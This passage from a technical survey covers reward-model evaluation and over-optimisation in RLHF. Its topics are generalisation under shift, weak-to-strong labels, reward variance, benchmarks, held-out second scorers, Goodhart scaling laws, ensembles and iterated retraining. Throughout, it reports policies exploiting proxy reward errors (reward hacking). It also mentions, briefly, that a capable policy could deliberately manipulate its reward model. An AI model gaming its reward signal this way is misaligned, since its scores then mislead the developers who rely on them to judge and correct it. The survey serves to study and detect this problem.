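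Reward models often did well when only the subject or format changed. After fine-tuning on Python programming problems, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. It did much worse when following the instruction meant doing something that helpful text on the internet rarely does. In one test, the prompt forbids a certain kind of answer but mentions a $100 reward for giving it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher. They also scored correct answers higher when the instruction explicitly called for wrong ones.

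The same model's choices matched the correct labels on only 66% of test examples, but they matched a simple rule on 70%. The rule was to pick the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more predictable to the pretrained model. Clymer and colleagues doubt that the model learned this rule from its training pairs, because the rule's accuracy on those pairs hardly predicted how often the model and the rule later made the same mistakes. They suggest that the model may instead pick up features that are common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, but they consider the evidence weak.

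They collected 15 of the hardest shifts into the GENIES benchmark and compared several training methods. The table includes each method's average gain over the perplexity rule on the shifted pairs, as a percentage of the accuracy the model could reach if trained on the target task.

| Method | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Gain on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, standard fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 94 | 4 |
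| Mass mean shift, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad | 86 | 12 |

The maximum possible gain was about 48%. Selecting a method by its accuracy on familiar pairs would have favoured LoRA, which generalised less well. Even mass mean shift was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. The researchers chose shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly, so this result is not an estimate of how often reward models fail. A score well below 50% means that the model has learned a rule that reliably ranks the worse response higher, and reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards worse responses.

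Larger models generalised better when the subject changed, but on average they did no better on the shifts designed to expose whether a model had learned the wrong rules. Results for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B correlated at 0.90 across the 69 shifts, so a developer can test a small reward model to find likely problems early in a larger one of the same family.

### Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

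Le and colleagues studied preference shifts in weak-to-strong generalisation, a setting that imitates a future in which people have to supervise models whose work they can't fully judge. A small model takes the people's place and labels preference pairs for a larger one.

They divided each dataset's training pairs in half. They trained a teacher model with about 1 billion parameters on the original "gold" labels for one half, then used it to estimate the probability of each preference in the other half. They trained a student model with 8 billion parameters on those estimates alone. For comparison, they also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on gold labels. They used three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets, and tested each reward model on its own dataset and on the other two in its category. This table shows the accuracy of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

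| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, standard training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, encouraged to be confident | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Student, representations anchored | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Larger model, gold labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

On familiar pairs, the standard student scored almost 4 points higher than the student trained with a confidence term, but it scored lower on both unfamiliar datasets. The anchored student scored higher than both on all three datasets. Its training penalizes moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained model, which may preserve features useful beyond the training dataset.

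Labels from a weak teacher were only a small part of the problem. On a target dataset $T$, the accuracy that a student trained on another dataset $S$ lacks, compared with a large model trained on $T$'s own gold labels, splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{gold}_T)-A(\text{student}_S)=\big[A(\text{gold}_T)-A(\text{gold}_S)\big]+\big[A(\text{gold}_S)-A(\text{student}_S)\big].$$

All four terms are accuracies on $T$. The first bracket is the accuracy lost by training on a different dataset, and the second is the accuracy lost by using weak labels. With HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target, the standard student fell 18.2 points short, 11.7 of them because of the change of dataset. Averaged over all shifts, the change of dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and weak labels lowered it by a further 1.2 points with standard training or 0.2 with anchoring.

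Anchoring did not always help. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen version trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8%, below its teacher's 59.4%, and the larger Qwen model trained on gold labels also scored below the teacher.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, response style and annotation. Anthropic's labellers chose between two responses, HelpSteer3's graded how strongly they preferred one, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from disagreement about what makes a good answer. If two groups of annotators agree on 75% of pairs, a reward model that predicts one group perfectly will be 75% accurate on the other. Having the second group relabel the first group's pairs would measure that disagreement directly.

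### Pairs in which both responses are good

Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, and reward models are less accurate on these responses. If testers keep only the pairs in which both responses score above a threshold, accuracy falls as they raise the threshold. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the training data contains few of them. Their scores also tend to be close together, which would reduce accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model. If, for illustration, the scores differed by 1.5 in a typical pair and by 0.3 in a pair of good responses, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict accuracies of 82% and 57%.

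A drop from 82% to 57% would then not indicate a fault in the scores, but a drop to 50% would mean that the reward model can no longer rank the responses that matter most. Developers can check for this failure by reporting accuracy and calibration separately for high-scoring pairs, since an overall average could hide it if most test pairs contain an obviously bad response. One of the 15 GENIES shifts tests a similar problem by training reward models to compare poor responses and testing them on better ones.

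### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses does not guarantee fast learning. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy training also depends on the distances between them. They measure those distances by the reward variance, which for two responses $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy is

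$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose half of the policy's replies to the presenter are sympathetic and half are blunt. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly, but the sympathetic replies score barely above average, so each update barely changes the policy. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the same accuracy and 1,600 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the gold reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$, with the variance averaged over the training prompts. If every prompt were like this one, that minimum time would be about 12 times longer with the closer scores.

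Multiplying the scores by a constant would also raise the variance, so the researchers put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have a low variance on that scale if it mainly separates sensible text from responses that the policy almost never writes, such as gibberish. The variance therefore depends on the policy, and the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

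To test the theory, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's own pairs and on-policy pairs. The responses in the on-policy pairs came from the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. They also made a "flattened" reward by shrinking the differences between gold scores without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback pairs |
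|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The flattened reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

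The negative correlation may not hold in general, because it includes a reward that the researchers flattened on purpose. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy rose together, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more. The five models do provide clear evidence about response shift. The one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs had the highest accuracy on such pairs, so a developer with only the original dataset's test split would have chosen it, but it had the lowest accuracy on the policy's responses.

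A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in proxy reward but not the best gold reward, because it was inaccurate. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because over-optimisation becomes more likely. Accuracy and variance do not conflict in best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

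### RewardBench 2 and its link to trained policies

Benchmarks give developers a common set of held-out preferences, but a high score is useful only if it predicts better policies. The original RewardBench, from 2024, reused many prompts from existing evaluations. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

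*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original RewardBench with a set of 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased messages that people had sent to chatbots, and the researchers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations to reduce contamination. The benchmark covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. In most of these categories, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25%. Prompts in the ties category, such as "name a colour of the rainbow", have several correct answers. To do well on them, a reward model must leave a larger gap between its scores for right and wrong answers than among its scores for the right answers.

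Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The new prompts are one possible reason, but choosing among four responses instead of two could by itself account for much of the drop. A reward model that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons would pick the good response over three bad ones about 73% of the time if its errors were independent ($0.9^3$).

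Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven evaluations. The average result correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. This is strong evidence that the score predicts best-of-n performance, although including both weak and strong reward models makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Most of the evaluations covered mathematics, code, facts or checkable instructions, so they provide less evidence about replies to an anxious presenter.

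The link with reinforcement learning was much weaker. The researchers trained the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations, and a comparable DPO model averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores led to worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model, as long as they suited the policy. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which may have hidden some differences between the reward models.

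Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy belonged to the Tülu family, although both descend from the same pretrained model. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model and prompts, instead of using the published reward model directly.

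### Newer benchmarks and tests on the policy's own responses

Benchmarks from 2026 also measure a reward model's calibration and the soundness of its reasons, in addition to whether it picked the right response. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of models from RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though some did well on only one of the two measures. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing. On HelpSteer3, their accuracy correlated only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also considered whether the reasons were sound correlated 0.95. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes policy quality hard to predict from accuracy.

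There is less evidence for dialogue. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-n results and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Both correlations are weak, though two older personalised benchmarks reached at most 0.14. *PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations, which are closer to the presenter's request. To check the benchmark, the researchers had reward models choose among 16 replies and graded the choices with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text. They describe BERTScore as a surface-level measure that doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the chosen reply would help someone.

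A developer with a particular policy in mind can test reward models directly on its responses. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) gives a procedure for replacing one reward model with another. The developer samples about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and scores them with both reward models, on the scale that training will use. For any behaviour $f$, such as length, the developer then calculates the covariance between $f$ and the change in reward $\Delta r$ within each prompt and averages it over the prompts:

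$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big].$$

Suppose three replies to the presenter have 50, 100 and 150 words, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The covariance between length and score change is positive, so if other prompts show the same pattern, the new reward model will probably make the policy's replies longer than the old one would. The same calculation with a stronger judge's ratings as $f$, in place of length, forecasts whether quality will rise or fall. The covariance's sign gives only the direction of the change, and predicting its size requires data from an earlier change to the same training pipeline. The forecast can also fail once the policy has moved far from its starting point, so the procedure repeats the test on new responses at later checkpoints.

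## Scoring the policy with a reward model it was not trained on

Testing a reward model before reinforcement learning can only cover the responses available then, and the policy may later find high-scoring responses unlike any in the test pairs. Developers can watch for this during training by scoring the policy's responses to held-out prompts with a second reward model not used in training. If the first model's score keeps rising while the second model's levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the first.

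### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran this test on an early Anthropic assistant. They split their human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, to score the policy's responses throughout the run. The difference between the two models' scores estimates the reward gap, with the test model standing in for the gold reward.

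Raw scores from two reward models have different zero points, so Bai and colleagues first subtracted from each model's scores its average on a held-out set of several thousand samples. As an invented example, suppose the train model averages 1.5 on that set and scores the policy at 3.9, while the test model averages −0.5 and scores the policy at 1.3. The corrected scores are 2.4 and 1.8, a gap of 0.6.

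The experiment used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and had two versions. Every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in the first version and against a reward model of its own size in the second. Test reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, giving 49 combinations of policy and test model in each version.

In all cases the train and test scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. Bai and colleagues report that the divergence began at about 150,000 training samples. After that point the train model's scores overstated the policy's improvement, though the policy was not necessarily getting worse.

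Bai and colleagues also conclude that larger reward models are more robust. As evidence, they compare policies of different sizes after 200,000 training samples. The policies' scores differed more under larger test models, which suggests that those models are better at distinguishing how well policies perform. This evidence is indirect, because a policy trained against one of those models could still exploit it. Policies trained against small reward models provide better evidence, since the 52-billion-parameter model eventually gave them poor scores. Even this comparison probably favours the large reward model somewhat, because large train and test models are likely to make some of the same errors.

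The researchers do not consider the experiments conclusive, because the train and test models may fail in the same ways. If labellers in both halves of the data liked confident reassurance, both models would reward it, and their scores would agree while the policy's answers got worse. The policies also had little chance to exploit a preference for long answers, because these runs limited responses to 32 tokens, versus 128 in the project's other runs.

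Holding out half of the pairs lowers a reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, according to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data.

The researchers also checked their later policies more directly by having crowdworkers talk with two versions of the assistant at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They converted these choices into Elo scores, which showed much smaller improvements than the reward model's scores on held-out prompts had predicted. On those prompts, the policy wrote only the last reply of an existing conversation, but in the crowdworkers' conversations, the versions being tested had also written the earlier replies. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. That part was a shift gap, which a second reward model scoring replies to the same held-out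 prompts would not have detected.

### A large reward model in place of people

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the ground truth. This gold model labelled the response it scored higher as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

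The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for which a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among the policy's answers.

| Answers to choose from | The proxy's choice | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
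| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 100 answers available, the proxy selected a nonsensical answer instead of the right one. The last row also shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. Scores for a single question vary like this, so the rise and fall are clear only in averages over many questions.

### Where the gold reward peaks

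Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Bai and colleagues had found that reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$ for much of training. They explain that a small policy change of size $\varepsilon$ changes the reward in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but the KL divergence in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so the reward changes in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

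Measured from the starting policy's average, the gold reward followed these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and differ between the two methods. The larger $a$ is, the faster the gold reward rises at first, and the larger $b$ is, the sooner it turns down. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak $d^*$, and substituting that back gives its height $R^*$:

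$$a-2b\,d^*=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\quad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b};$$

$$a-b\log d^*-b=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=e^{a/b-1},\quad R^*=b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

For best-of-n with $n$ samples, the KL divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ (strictly, this is an upper bound). With illustrative values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, or a KL of 4 nats. Reaching it takes about 147 samples.

| Samples per prompt | KL (nats) | Gold gain |
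|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain. The gold reward would return to its starting level only at $d=4$, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so a developer is unlikely to make a policy worse than its starting point by drawing too many samples.

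Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each update starts from the already changed policy. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ (also invented values), the peak is at $d\approx4.5$, a KL of 20 nats. If $b$ were 0.35, the peak would be at 41 nats. A small error in estimating $b$ can therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one, and a KL limit that worked for one reward model may be much too high or too low for another.

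Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples. The formula then accurately predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the very start of training, because its slope at $d=0$ is infinite.

### Noise and unfamiliar responses

To explain the two constants, Gao and colleagues borrow from a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score $\hat x$, the average gold reward is

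$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If $X$ and $Z$ have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A reply to the panicking presenter that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, because part of a high score is luck. With best-of-n, this also happens on held-out prompts, because the proxy selects among new responses to each one.

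Random error of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training pairs, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the training data, and at those lengths longer answers are no longer better. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write such long answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts.

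On this reading, random error explains why $a$ is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and $b$ reflects failures on unfamiliar responses. Suppose that the proxy score in the best-of-n example rises as $2d$. At the peak, where $d=2$, the proxy score has risen by 4 points and the gold reward by 1. Random error accounts for 2 of the 3 points of difference, because $a$ is half the slope of the proxy score, and failures on unfamiliar responses account for the other point.

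The classification also includes adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that can.

### What changes the peak

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, but $b$ fell steadily as the proxies grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. This result, obtained with the same gold model scoring every policy, supports Bai and colleagues' conclusion about larger reward models.

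More preference data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but making one pass over four times as many improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data, but a more recent study proposes one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model optimisation as choosing among responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$,

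$$\text{gold gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The gain is limited either by how far the policy may move or by how much the comparisons reveal, whichever is smaller. With $p=1$ for simplicity, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises the ceiling set by the data from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. It also raises the KL worth using from about 8 nats to 15. Data therefore helps, but a developer needs a great deal more of it to justify a modestly higher KL limit.

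The theory makes the simplifying assumption that a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared, whereas a real reward model generalises to similar responses. Still, the predicted formula fitted well when Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They optimised with best-of-n and by tilting the policy towards high-scoring responses, so the formula has not yet been tested on a full PPO run.

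Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cited these two when it surveyed the evidence about policy size four years later.

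The method of optimisation matters more. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked similar, though reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first and later reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues left the standard KL penalty out of most runs. When they included it, the policy's proxy score was higher at any given KL but its gold score was not, so the gap between them widened. The penalty acted like early stopping, since it limited how far the policy moved without improving its responses along the way. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

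### Limits of a synthetic gold model

The gold model makes it possible to measure over-optimisation exactly, but only relative to that model's scores. People may prefer answers that merely look right, and a reward model trained on their choices will also score those answers highly. If it then serves as the gold model, a policy that learns to produce such answers will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

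The labels also lacked the random disagreement found among human labellers. Because the gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, the gold model's preferences may have been easier for the proxies to learn than people's preferences. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the gold reward rises and then falls, but much weaker evidence about the KL at which human ratings of a particular chatbot would start to fall.

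### How independent the second scorer has to be

A second reward model can reveal only the errors that it does not share with the first. The regressional model can be extended to show how much this matters. Let each reward model's score be the gold reward $X$, plus an error $S$ that both models share, plus an error of its own with variance $V_Z$. If all of these are independent and normally distributed, then for every point that the policy gains under the first model, the expected gains are

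$$\text{second model: }\frac{V_X+V_S}{V_X+V_S+V_Z},\qquad\text{gold: }\frac{V_X}{V_X+V_S+V_Z}.$$

If $V_X=1$ and $V_S=V_Z=0.5$, then when the first model's score rises by 4 points, the second model's rises by 3 and the gold reward by 2. The developer sees a gap of 1 point when the real gap is 2. If all the errors were shared, the two reward models would agree and the developer would see no gap.

Reward models can share errors because they share preference data, pretraining or annotators.

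| Second reward model | What it still shares with the first |
|---|---|
| Same preference pairs, different random seed | Data, pretraining and annotators |
| The other half of the pairs, as in Bai and colleagues' test | Pretraining and annotators |
| The other half, with a separately pretrained model | Annotators and their instructions |
| New annotators and a separately pretrained model | Biases that most people have |

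To measure the effect of shared pretraining, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks, one of which used Bai and colleagues' helpfulness conversations.

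On held-out helpfulness pairs, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model to pick the best of $n$ responses and scored that response with the others. Models from the same pretraining run as the first gave the picked responses clearly higher scores than models from other runs did. Since the runs differed only in random seed, the higher scores almost certainly came from errors that models from the same run share. Larger reward models shared errors too. Disagreement among the models also grew during reinforcement learning, most of all when the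 KL penalty was weak.

Bai and colleagues built both reward models on language models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the two-halves test may have understated over-optimisation. The divergence after 150,000 samples is still good evidence of over-optimisation, but the agreement before that point is weaker evidence that the early gains were real.

Separate pretraining does not remove a bias that comes from the annotators or their instructions. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. The researchers attribute this to their harmlessness data, for which crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a sensitive message would be. Both halves of such data have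 the same flaw, so two reward models, one trained on each half, would probably both give a high score to a reply that sends the panicking presenter to a therapist.

Dividing the pairs by annotator, so that no person contributes to both halves, would reveal the quirks of individual labellers, but not those that most labellers share. To detect shared quirks, developers need people with different instructions or a scorer that was not trained on these preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues used a prompted judge alongside a larger reward model because they suspected that the larger model's errors would be correlated with those of the models under test. When scorers disagree, reporting their results separately is more informative than averaging them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does this by ranking policies separately for each evaluator.

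### Training against several reward models at once

Developers can also use extra reward models during training, as an ensemble that scores each response jointly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models. The first takes their mean, and the second, worst-case optimisation, takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

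$$R=\text{mean of the scores}-\lambda\times\text{variance of the scores}.$$

Suppose five reward models score two replies to the presenter (invented numbers, with $\lambda=0.5$).

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and practical | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Six warm paragraphs | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

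One of the five models overrates the long reply so much that the reply wins by the mean, but it loses under the other two rules. If all five overrated it that much, it would win under every rule.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in random seed. The researchers also ran a version with 25% of the pairs deliberately mislabelled, to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n and proxies of 44 million parameters, all three rules ended with a higher gold score than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules did not lead to over-optimisation even at 12,500 samples, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. These gains were measured at the end of optimisation, when the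 single model's gold score may already have fallen from its peak, so they would be smaller if optimisation against the single model had stopped at that peak.

With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, and the policy learned noticeably less as a result. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough to get most of the benefit.

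Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion with human preference data. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some errors remained in all of them. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summarisers became too wordy when trained for quality and too brief when trained for factual accuracy. In one case, every member of the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user.

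The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment came from the gold model, so any bias in them counted as correct, and the mislabelling was random. The remaining errors were mostly ones that the ensemble's members could make independently, which are the errors an ensemble can remove. In the variance model above, averaging five reward models would raise the real share of the proxy's gain from 50% to 62.5%, but averaging more could never raise it above 67%, because the shared error remains.

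Scores are also hard to combine because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next. If one member scores every reply to the presenter's message 3 points lower than the others do, its score will always be the minimum, whatever it has learned about the replies. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the scores in each pair close to zero.

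The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation it takes, since every member has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that save computation by sharing more of the model, such as putting several scoring heads on one network or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members that share more of the model will also share more of their errors.

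### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Another remedy, called iterated RLHF, is to collect preferences on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week. To check that the benefit did not simply come from having more data, they trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection and another on a mixture of the same size, two thirds of which came from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the reward model that used the mixture.

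Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough prediction of how much repeated retraining should help. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, and that distances add up across rounds. The total gold gain is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

In the earlier example with $b=0.4$ and $d\approx4.5$, a second round would add 1.2 points, a third 0.7 and a fourth 0.5. Retraining would reduce the losses that $b$ represents but not those from random error, which lower $a$. These diminishing gains follow from the assumptions. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, although a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), presents the diminishing gains as a finding of their analysis.

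In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter proxy reward models. In each round, the gold model labelled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the gold reward improved, though most methods gained little after the third round. Every method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth round.

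In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that KL as long as each round restarted from the original fine-tuned policy. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage must come from having more data, since 1,000 comparisons is a very small set and the pooled set was four times as large by the end. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh responses helped even without more data.

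The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable option, although it discards what the policy has learned. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, using equal samples of preferences from every round, it over-optimised early, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better reward model did not repair the over-optimised policy, probably because its responses by then had too little variety to learn from. Catching over-optimisation during a round is therefore safer than relying on the next round to correct it.

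Average scores may not reveal overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions. At high KL, the two distributions diverged again in every round, even in later rounds when the averages were close. The high end of the distribution matters most because the policy learns to write more of the responses that score highest.

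Iterated training also makes it harder to keep a second reward model independent. The proxy does best when trained on all the preferences, but if those include the second model's pairs, the second model is no longer held out. If developers keep its pairs separate but never add to them, it will gradually become less accurate on the policy's new responses. In each round, developers therefore need to reserve some of the new comparisons for the second model and never train the proxy on them.

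## Detecting gains that exist only in the judge's score

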